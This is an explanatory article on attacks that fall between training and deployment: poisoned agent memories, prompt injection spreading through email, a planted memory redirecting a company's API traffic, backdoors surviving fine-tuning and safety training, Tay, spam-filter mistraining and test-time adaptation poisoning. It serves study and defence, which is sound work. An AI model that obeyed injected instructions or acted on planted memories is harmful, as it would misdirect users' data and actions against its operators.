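# Persistent memory, user feedback and hosted fine-tuning: attacks that fall between training and deployment

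## What is the difference between attacking a model in training and attacking it in use?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack systems that learn from data and how to defend them. People in the field usually sort attacks by when they happen. Slipping bad examples into the data a model learns from is a training-time attack, while typing a trick question into a finished chatbot is a deployment-time attack.

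This two-stage split suits a model that doesn't change after release. Many AI systems now change while people use them. Some keep notes on past conversations and read them back weeks later. Some companies train their next model on what users typed and how they rated the answers, and some let customers train a hosted model further. An attacker can make a lasting change to such a system through ordinary use, which makes it hard to say whether the attack took place in training or in use.

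### How a model learns and how it runs

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. The training algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the *loss*), shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this with the next example. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labelled as spam or legitimate. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one).

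Developers seldom release a language model straight after this *pre-training*. They first do *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the process with InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. After pre-training the model on internet text, OpenAI fine-tuned it on a small set of ideal answers. People then compared answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones they preferred. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. People's text or judgements influence the weights at nearly every stage, so an attacker has several stages to target.

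*Inference* means running a trained model on a new input, ordinarily without changing its weights. Besides its weights, a language model uses its *context*, the text it receives for one response. This may include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and documents that a search tool has fetched. When a chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation, it is usually because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Once the user closes the conversation, that text no longer reaches the model unless something has stored it.

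An *agent* is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The program carries out the action the model picks, puts the result into the next context, and calls the model again. Many agents also have a *memory*, meaning text or records they store in one session and read in another.

### Poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and backdoors

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker plants data so that a system learns or stores something the attacker wants. Spam filters were among the first targets. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker writes spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trains on these emails learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

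An *evasion* attack alters a model's input without changing the model. Researchers caused an image classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Others printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system fail to recognize the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else.

*Prompt injection* is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. Suppose a model built into an email program reads a stranger's message containing an order to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list. If the model complies, the attack spreads like a computer worm. This is possible because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old technique for inserting database commands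 into a field meant for data.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An attacker must act twice to use a backdoor, once to plant it and once to show the trigger, so backdoors do not fit neatly into a division between attacks in training and attacks in use.

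### The two stages as NIST defines them

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It defines the stages separately for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on).

In predictive AI, an algorithm learns the model from data during training, and the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data during deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's code, and can use that control for some form of poisoning. During deployment, Vassilev and colleagues write, "the ML model is already trained", and the remaining attacks are evasion, privacy attacks that extract information about the model or its training data, and attacks that slow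 the service down or exhaust it. They note that the research literature "predominantly considers" attacks that could occur at one of these stages or the other.

For generative AI, they call the same split between training and deployment "one major division". The training stage often consists of pre-training and fine-tuning. The deployment stage covers everything that happens once people can reach the model, including fetching outside documents when a request arrives and running agents. Prompt injection is a deployment-stage attack.

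The label depends on when the attacker acts, not when the harm occurs. Poisoning a spam filter's training data is a training-time attack, even though the harm comes after release.

The word "poisoning" is used more loosely elsewhere. NIST's glossary ties it to the training stage, but the taxonomy's chapter on indirect prompt injection has an entry for "knowledge base poisoning", in which the attacker plants a document in the collection that a deployed system searches. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) drops the restriction and counts both corrupting a model in training and corrupting an agent's memory at inference time as poisoning. This wider sense is more useful here because it doesn't specify the stage at which the attacker planted the material.

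The division is still used for agents. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, asked industry and researchers for information on agent security, with comments due in March 2026. Its request listed the risks of models that encounter hostile data, such as through indirect prompt injection, separately from the risks of models that are insecure to begin with, such as through data poisoning. An agent that writes hostile data into its memory, and is insecure from then on as a result, belongs under both.

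### The assumption that the split rests on

A little notation makes it easier to see what the split takes for granted. Let $x$ be the input to a system and $y$ its output. Let $s$ be the *system state*: everything that carries over from one interaction to the next, which means the weights and also any memory, stored skills and configuration. Then

$$y = F(s, x)$$

where $F$ stands for the whole process of producing a response, including any step in which the software looks something up in memory and adds it to the context. The system may also have a rule for changing its state after an interaction:

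$$s' = U(s, x, y, \text{feedback})$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, and feedback is whatever comes back afterwards, such as a user's rating.

If $U$ does nothing during use, then $s' = s$ after every interaction. The state keeps its release value, $s_0$, and every output is $F(s_0, x)$ for the current $x$. An attacker can therefore change the output only by changing $s_0$ before release, which is a training-time attack, or by changing $x$ during use, which has an effect only as long as that input lasts. In this setting, attacks are either training-time or use-time, except for those such as backdoors that need both changes.

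Now suppose $U$ changes the state. The system receives the first user's input $x_1$ in state $s_0$ and moves to $s_1 = U(s_0, x_1, \ldots)$. The second user, who may be a stranger to the first, receives $F(s_1, x_2)$. If the first user was an attacker, the attack arrived during deployment and required no more access than any customer has. By the time it reaches the second user, it is part of the state, which is where a training-time attacker would have put it.

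Freezing the weights is not enough to make $U$ idle, since the weights are only one part of $s$. Several common practices bring $U$ to life:

- Some models adjust their own weights on the inputs they receive in use, a practice called test-time adaptation (or continual learning, when the training runs on over a stream of new data).
- Users rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the model on those ratings.
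- A developer keeps logs of conversations and later uses them as training data.
- A customer uploads a dataset to a provider's fine-tuning service, and the provider trains and hosts a changed model.
- Somebody other than the agent's owner gets text into its memory, for instance through a web page that the agent reads.
- An agent writes down lessons or skills from its own work and consults them in later tasks.

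These differ a good deal in speed. An agent can write a memory within seconds, while a conversation log may sit unused for months until the next training run. The notation leaves out this delay, but it matters to defenders because somebody could still inspect the data during that time.

An older example from industry shows that both stage labels can apply to the same attack once $U$ is active. Some plants use machine learning to detect cyberattacks on their control systems. Sensor readings drift as equipment ages, so operators often retrain the detector on data they collect while the plant runs. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors until the detector accepts them as normal and misses the real attack. They place the imitation "at training time", which is correct for the detector's next version, but the attacker carries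 it out entirely against a system in full operation.

### Durable influence

These cases differ from an ordinary prompt injection because they involve *durable influence*, an effect on later behaviour that remains after the input that caused it is gone. To check for it, a tester can run two copies of a system whose histories are identical except for one early input, which is hostile for one copy and harmless for the other. Once that input is no longer in either copy's context, both receive the same new input. If they respond differently, the early input has had a durable influence. Because a language model's output is partly random, a real test has to compare how often each response occurs over many runs. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind for agents. The attack writes an edited value into the agent's memory before a task begins, and the paper measures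 the attack's severity by how much worse the agent does than with clean memory.

The condition that the original input be gone is important for separating these attacks from ordinary prompt injection. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studies an attack in two steps. In one session, a request leads an agent to look up compliance rules in an organisation's document store and save what it finds to memory, and one of the documents contains a malicious instruction. In a later session, the agent acts on that instruction. The experimenters gave every session a new identifier, which wiped the earlier conversation history. Without the wipe, the agent could have read the instruction further up in the same conversation, and the experiment would have shown only prompt injection with a long context.

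A durable effect may not be permanent, so how long it lasts has to be measured. *MemMorph* (2026) describes an attack that plants records in an agent's memory to influence which tool the agent picks. The experimenters inserted three such records once, then left them alone while the memory grew from 300 to 2,000 harmless records. The attack still succeeded in 43.1% of cases. Dilution alone did not stop it, though this was a simulation of long use, and a memory system that regularly prunes old entries might do better.

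An attack can have durable influence whether it happens in training or in use. Classic data poisoning has it because the effect stays in the weights long after the model has trained on the poisoned examples. A sticker on a road sign does not, since the classifier works normally again once the sign is out of view. A planted memory also has durable influence, even though the attacker never came near a training run. Durable influence can be useful too, as when an assistant remembers a user's allergy, so switching $U$ off is an unattractive defence.

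### What depends on the label

Labelling an attack "training-time" or "deployment-time" shapes what a security team assumes about the attacker. "Training-time" implies someone with access to the data or the model, such as a dishonest supplier, or a person who buys a lapsed web domain that a public dataset still points to and fills it with new content. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. "Deployment-time" implies a user who can send queries, or an outsider who controls a page the model will read. Many people have this kind of access, and it is easy to get. When ordinary queries feed into the system's stored state, these people can have a lasting effect on it, and a risk assessment that rates poisoning as difficult will be too optimistic.

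The label also suggests who should defend against the attack. Whoever assembles the data and trains the model defends against training-time attacks, by filtering the examples or checking a download against a cryptographic fingerprint released by the dataset's publisher. Whoever runs the application defends against attacks at deployment, by screening inputs, monitoring, banning abusive accounts and limiting what the model can access. With generative AI these are often different organisations. When a poisoned conversation log passes from one to the other, each may reasonably believe that the other is checking it.

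The attacks also differ in how hard they are to repair. Ending the session is usually enough to clear a plain prompt injection from the system, because the next session starts clean, but it doesn't undo actions already taken, such as sending an email. Poisoned weights are much harder to fix. The developer can retrain from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, or try *unlearning*, a set of techniques that adjust the weights to remove the influence of particular data. Fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough, because researchers have found backdoors in pre-trained models that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Repairing a poisoned memory means finding the record and deleting it.

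*MemPoison* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker tells an agent that the company's production API, the interface its software connects to, has moved to a new address that belongs to the attacker. The agent stores this as a fact. Suppose the company notices traffic going to the wrong place, decides the cause is a prompt injection, and restarts the agent. The record is still in memory, so the next session can read it and send traffic to the same address. If the company instead decides that someone has poisoned the model and pays for a retrained one, the new model still reads the same memory.

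## How were earlier systems that learned from the public attacked?

Attackers could make lasting changes to deployed systems long before agents had memories. In the 2000s, some spam filters and intrusion detectors retrained on whatever data they received, and researchers worked out in detail how an outsider could exploit this. The best-known case, from 2016, is also the hardest to interpret.

### Tay

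Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay was an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

By the end of that day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that it had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took the bot offline within 24 hours of the launch and apologised that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally released Tay again during a test on 30 March, and it tweeted about drugs.

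Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, made the apology in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for Tay chatbot's offensive tweets*, Lee wrote that his team had stress-tested Tay before release and that an earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, already had some 40 million users in China. He attributed the failure to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A company spokesperson had already blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement to eWeek, quoted in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

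The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that Microsoft had traced Tay's posts to a simple trick in which a user tweeted "repeat after me" and Tay repeated whatever followed. The newspaper's quotes from Lee don't mention the trick, so its attribution to Microsoft is unsupported. If the trick alone produced the posts, Tay had learned nothing and would have behaved the same way with the next user.

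Repetition can't explain all of Tay's posts, though. Ingram described offensive posts that replied to users' questions, and eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting people and later generated remarks of its own. Those remarks may show that earlier conversations had changed the bot, but they could also have come from material already in the system before launch, or from users who steered a single conversation.

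Microsoft does not appear to have explained how Tay updated itself, or how often, though popular accounts assume that it learned from its users. Ingram called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes the bot as using people's responses to refine its conversational model. The line on the website doesn't settle the question, because it goes on to promise an experience "more personalized for you", and a bot can remember one user's chats without changing how it treats anyone else. There is therefore no source for the claim that Twitter users retrained Tay in a day, or for the claim that it only ever repeated what people told it to say. Settling the matter would require Tay's logs, or a comparison of two copies of the bot, one of which had never interacted with the abusive users.

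### Mistraining a spam filter

The evidence is much better for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, because researchers attacked their own copy and published the results. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, say once a week, on all the email its staff have received. Anyone who knows a staff member's address can add to that training data by sending them an email.

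The attack assumes that the attacker writes the body of an email but doesn't control its headers, and that the organisation always labels the attack emails as spam. Careful labelling by hand doesn't prevent the attack, because the emails really are spam and the damage comes from the other words in them.

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. If $p_s(w)$ is the share of spam emails that contain the word $w$, and $p_h(w)$ is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, the raw score is

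$$P_S(w) = \frac{p_s(w)}{p_s(w) + p_h(w)}$$

Each word's score ranges from 0, which indicates legitimate mail, to 1, which indicates spam. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a new email into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the email legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

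A few emails can change a word's score a lot because most words are rare. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is about 0.09, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. If an attacker then sends 101 spam emails that all contain "invoice", the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to about 0.68. The score of a word that already appears in half of all legitimate emails would barely change.

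In the *dictionary attack*, the attacker does this to every word at once. Nelson and colleagues filled emails with the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, or with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. They tested the attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based largely on mail from the energy company Enron. With a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

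The same group ran the attacks again on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 emails, with attack emails making up 1% of the training set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, report what then happened to legitimate mail:

| Words in the attack emails | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
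| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

An attacker might want this because a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

The 1% figure makes the attack look stealthier than it is, because an email that contains a whole dictionary is enormous. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, those in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. One reader on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. He also said that a 2004 report had described something very similar, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. The experiments show that the filter was vulnerable, but they are not evidence that anyone attacked it this way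 in practice.

The *focused attack* is less conspicuous and aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends the victim spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. By the time the bid arrives, the filter has learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker with partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target email with a fixed probability. They used 20 target emails and an inbox of 5,000. With 300 attack emails (6% of the inbox, though the paper gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. The 2010 experiments used 35 targets and smaller inboxes, with 1% contamination. An attacker who guessed half the words got 23% of the targets labelled spam and 71%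 labelled unsure, and one who knew every word got 86% labelled spam. The later experiments show a larger effect from a smaller share of the mail, and neither set used many targets. Both show that an attacker can do a lot of damage without seeing the target email.

Barreno and colleagues propose a defence called "reject on negative impact", which tests how each email affects the filter's accuracy before the filter trains on it. The defence worked far better against dictionary emails than against focused ones.

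An attacker can also train the filter to let spam through. Barreno and colleagues use the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as an example. The attacker first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which looks like harmless advice. The two messages use the same words, so a filter that considers each word separately can't distinguish them. If it learns from the harmless version as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the pitch. The attacker has to time the sales campaign to start after the filter has retrained.

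### What it costs to move a detector

Researchers had to measure by experiment how much effort an attack on SpamBayes took, but they could calculate it for a simpler kind of system, the *anomaly detector*. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Kloft and Laskov studied one in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) and, at greater length, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). Their detector represents each request to a web server as a point in space and takes the average of the normal points as its centre. It accepts a new point within a distance $r$ of the centre and flags anything further away.

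Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so the detector updates its centre after every point it accepts. It ignores the points it flags, so an obvious attack never shifts the centre.

Suppose an attacker has a malicious request that lies outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add to the stored data by sending requests, but can't edit it. The best strategy is to send a harmless request that lies just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, and the centre and boundary move slightly in that direction, so the next request can go a little further. After enough of these requests, the malicious one lies inside the accepted region.

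How many requests this takes depends on what the detector does with old data. Say it starts with $n$ clean points and never forgets any. The attacker's $k$-th point lies at distance $r$ from the centre and becomes one of $n + k$ points in the average, so it moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. Each new point counts for less than the one before. After $i$ attack points the total movement is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{r}{n+k} \;\le\; r\int_{n}^{n+i}\frac{dx}{x} \;=\; r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

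The attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ points to move the centre by $D$ radii. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had already published this exponential lower bound in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006).

If the detector keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, it must discard something whenever it adds a new one. In the version easiest to analyse, it discards the equivalent of one point at the current average. Every attack point then has weight $1/n$ and moves the centre by $r/n$, however many came before it. After $i$ attack points, the centre has moved by $r \cdot i/n$.

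With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by $5r$ takes about 147,000 points if the detector keeps all past data, and 5,000 if it keeps a fixed window. The attacker's method and target are the same in both cases, so the rule for updating the centre accounts for the almost thirtyfold difference. Keeping all past data isn't an easy fix because, as Kloft and Laskov point out, it defeats the purpose of updating. A detector that keeps years of old traffic can't follow a legitimate change either.

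The figure of $r \cdot i/n$ is exact only for that way of discarding data. If the detector discards a random point, the figure holds on average. Kloft and Laskov say only that discarding the oldest point "can also be handled similarly", and the attack may well take less effort in that case, because the oldest points are furthest behind the moving centre. They expected a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one to be harder to attack, because it keeps its data more varied. In simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and when the data had many dimensions it moved faster than under the simple averaging rule.

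The calculation also assumes a clean start, a fixed radius, and an attacker who knows the detector's state and sends all the new traffic. A distance of $5r$ is much larger than real attackers need. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 real exploits against recorded traffic from a research institute's web server and found that they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Over such a short distance, the two update rules hardly differ, so keeping all past data protects only against distant targets. For $0.18r$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs about 180 points with a fixed window and about 197 if the detector discards nothing.

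Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic does much more. Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of the new points come from the attacker and the rest are genuine. The attacker's points push the centre outwards, while genuine points pull it back towards where it started, and the pull gets stronger the further it has moved. The two balance at an expected displacement of

$$r \cdot \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

and the attacker can't expect to get beyond this, however long the attack goes on. To move the centre by $5r$, the attacker would need to supply about 83% of the traffic. For the real exploits the figure was between 5% and 15%. In a simulation with one of the more distant exploits, the formula predicted that the attack would need 15.2% of the traffic, and it succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Five per cent may be out of reach on a busy public site, but it could be easy on a server that gets little traffic.

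This limit depends on the detector still accepting genuine traffic. Once the centre has moved, some genuine requests fall outside the boundary and the detector ignores them, so genuine traffic pulls the centre back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores the detector to a safe earlier state if it starts rejecting too many genuine requests. If the threshold for these rejections is low enough, the limit on the attacker stays almost the same. To apply the rule, the operator needs a way to recognise genuine requests without relying on the detector.

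## What happens when a model keeps adjusting its weights while in use?

Kloft and Laskov's detector adjusted only its centre as traffic came in. With test-time adaptation, an image classifier adjusts its own weights using the unlabelled pictures that users send.

Developers want models to keep adjusting their weights while in use because classifiers often fail on pictures that look different from their training data. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that recognised 93% of small photographs correctly, but only 65% of foggy versions and 19% of low-contrast ones. After adapting to 40 batches of pictures with the same flaw, it recognised 85% of the foggy versions and 84% of the low-contrast ones.

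### How a classifier adapts

Many methods work through *batch normalisation*, a step that occurs repeatedly inside a typical image classifier. The classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called features, from each picture. Batch normalisation rescales each feature $z$:

$$z' = \gamma \cdot \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights that the classifier learned in training. Normally all four stay fixed after release.

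The simplest form of adaptation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from whichever pictures arrive together in a batch. Fog changes the features of every picture in a similar way, so subtracting the batch's mean removes much of the change.

Tent, which Wang and colleagues proposed in *Tent* (2020), does this and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It has no labels to learn from, so it uses the classifier's uncertainty instead, measured as *entropy*:

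$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33. After each batch, Tent takes a gradient step that shifts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the direction that lowers the average entropy, and it uses the new values on the next batch. This often makes the classifier more accurate, but a classifier can be certain and wrong. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns that errors can accumulate under this kind of training even without an attacker.

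How long an attack on Tent lasts depends on which values it changes. The classifier discards the batch mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ after each batch, so a bad input can affect the other pictures in its batch but nothing later. Changes to the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ carry over to later batches, so an attacker can use them to affect later predictions.

An operator could prevent this by restoring the original weights after every batch, but that lowers accuracy. An older method, test-time training (TTT), adjusts the weights on a side task with a known answer, such as working out how far the software has rotated a picture. TTT can either reset the weights for each input or keep the changes, and Cong and colleagues note that it performs much better when it keeps them.

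### Ten bad pictures in a batch of 200

Suppose an attacker has supplied 10 of the 200 pictures in a batch. Take one feature, with a mean of $m$ over the 190 benign pictures, and let it have the value $m + a$ in each of the attacker's. The mean of the whole batch is then

$$\frac{190m + 10(m + a)}{200} = m + \frac{a}{20}$$

To shift the batch mean by $d$, the attacker needs pictures that sit $20d$ from the benign mean.

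Such extreme values also increase $\sigma$. Say the benign pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker wants to shift the mean by 1. With ten pictures at 20, the batch's standard deviation rises to about 4.5. A benign picture with a value of 0.5 would have kept roughly that value after normalisation (taking $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$), but now it gets about −0.11. If the later layers treat a positive value as a sign of a truck and a negative one as a sign of a car, the classifier may get this picture wrong, although nobody has altered it. A real classifier has many features, so an attacker can also shift many of them by smaller amounts.

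Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this with batches of 200. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights just before it adapts and can see the other users' pictures, as a malicious insider might, but can't change those pictures or the training data. In each trial they picked one benign picture and a wrong label at random, then used the classifier's gradients to design attack pictures to make the classifier give the benign picture that label.

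On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, 10 attack pictures succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures and only ten classes, the same number succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials, and it took 40 to get above 80%. The attack can also target all the benign pictures in a batch. With 20 attack pictures on ImageNet-C, the error rate on benign pictures rose from 43–48% to 70–79%.

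These numbers provide little evidence about lasting influence, because Wu and colleagues designed most of their attack pictures to exploit $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone and counted success only within the same batch. The attack takes place entirely in deployment. Like poisoning, it harms other people, but it doesn't affect the next batch if the classifier adapts only by recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

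One defence blends the batch's statistics with the fixed ones from training, and uses only the fixed ones in the last few layers. On a standard ImageNet classifier, it cut the success rate of an attack using 20 malicious pictures by about 50%, with little loss of accuracy, though an attacker who sends more pictures may still succeed.

### Damage that outlasts the batch

Cong and colleagues looked for lasting effects. Their attacker can only submit pictures, and doesn't know the classifier's architecture or see its answers. The attacker does know the adaptation method and can collect pictures similar to the training data, which makes it possible to train a substitute classifier, design harmful pictures against it, and send them to the real one. The researchers then measured accuracy on 1,000 separate pictures and prevented this measurement from permanently changing the classifier, so any drop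 came from the earlier inputs.

In the most striking result, ten poisoned pictures cut a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%. The classifier used DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation), which keeps a running average of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The attack didn't need a substitute classifier, because ordinary photographs with random noise added were enough.

The settings of the running average help explain why the attack needed so few inputs. The first input gets a weight of about 10%, and the weight falls with later inputs to a minimum of 0.5%. If the first ten inputs all come from the attacker, they make up about 55% of the average, but ten inputs that arrive after the weight reaches its minimum make up only about 5%. The headline result therefore depends on the attacker's inputs arriving first.

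A late attack can still work if it is large enough. In another DUA experiment, with blurred pictures, accuracy was 44% after 500 clean inputs followed by 500 poisoned ones. When the order was reversed, it was 66%, about the normal level. The effect of the poisoned pictures lasts, but it fades as genuine pictures come in, just as genuine traffic pulled back the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector.

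TTT was easier to attack than Tent because it adjusts far more of the weights. After 100 poisoned pictures, TTT's accuracy on blurred pictures fell by 37 percentage points to 27%. Tent's accuracy fell by only 3 to 12 points, depending on the type of picture, when about one input in five was poisoned. Cong and colleagues tried four defences on TTT. Only adversarial training, which includes attack pictures in the original training, prevented the drop, but it also lowered accuracy on benign pictures and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

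### How realistic are these attackers?

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that both sets of experiments may exaggerate the danger. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' experiments can read the weights as they change and see other users' pictures, which an outsider normally can't do when the model runs on a provider's server. The paper also objects that Cong and colleagues poison the classifier before it starts adapting to genuine inputs. That is a fair criticism of the ten-picture result, but Cong and colleagues also ran experiments in which poisoned and clean pictures were mixed.

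Su and colleagues give their own attacker the classifier's original weights, which are often public, and its answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker uses those answers to keep a substitute classifier up to date, and the attack pictures arrive among everyone else's. They modified the two earlier attacks to follow the same rules and measured the error rate on benign pictures from CIFAR-10-C:

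| Attack | Tent | EATA | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, modified | 26.0% | 18.9% | 17.7% |
| Cong and colleagues, modified | 33.8% | 23.4% | 16.6% |
| Su and colleagues, confident errors | 54.1% | 45.2% | 18.1% |
| Su and colleagues, uncertain errors | 73.9% | 29.7% | 17.5% |

The last attack uses pictures that make the classifier spread its probability roughly evenly across all the wrong classes. High uncertainty causes large gradient steps, which is why Tent does so badly. EATA resists this attack better because it adapts only to inputs with low entropy, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains. Pictures that the classifier confidently misclassifies pass this check and do more damage to EATA. CoTTA uses a slow-moving average of its weights, so a single batch has less effect.

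Without any adaptation, the classifier gets 43.8% of these pictures wrong. Under the strongest attack, an operator would have done better to leave the weights alone than to use Tent, but CoTTA still makes less than half as many errors as the fixed classifier. On ImageNet-C, however, a standard attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63.0% to 68.8%.

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had thought. This conclusion fits the earlier attacks and the more careful methods better than Tent, which their own attack nearly ruins. That attack works better when the poisoned pictures are constrained to have features similar to those of ordinary ones. With this constraint, the confident-error attack pushed Tent's error rate to 54.1%, while without it the rate stayed at 20.2%. A filter that looks for unusual data would therefore probably miss many of the most harmful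 pictures.

### Backdoors in models that learn new tasks

Test-time adaptation usually makes small corrections for a task the model has already learned. Continual learning trains the model on a series of new tasks or datasets and may change the weights much more. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains the main difficulty, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training tends to overwrite what the model learned before.

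Forgetting can also hinder an attacker. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors failed in continual learning because later training changed the weights they depended on. It presents two attacks designed to persist. Blind Task Backdoor subtly changes how the training software computes the loss across tasks. Latent Task Backdoor plants the trigger during a single task, in the parts of the model that change least afterwards. Both kept working as the model learned new tasks under several continual learning methods, and both evaded existing defences. Interfering with the loss requires much more access than an ordinary user has, so the first attack is closer to a supplier compromise than to the attacks on Tent.

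The second attack is a problem for defenders because preventing forgetting may also preserve the backdoor. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a well-known technique, elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to weights that were critical for earlier tasks. If a trigger depends on those weights, the technique would presumably protect it too.

An attacker might also use forgetting directly, by supplying data that overwrites one chosen ability and leaves the rest intact. The attacks by Cong and colleagues caused a general loss of accuracy. One version of the attack by Wu and colleagues was selective. It succeeded against a chosen picture in over 75% of trials and lowered accuracy on the other pictures by only about 2 points, but its success was again measured within a single batch.

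### Language models

Commercial language models generally don't adjust their weights while in use. Transformer explains that telling a chatbot during a conversation that it did well doesn't change its weights. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports a similar assessment from a March 2026 paper by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik. Products sold as "continuous learning" may update models more slowly. Datawizz (2026), for example, offers a service that turns usage data into training data and checks each update before rollout. These sources don't rule out that a provider updates weights live without advertising it.

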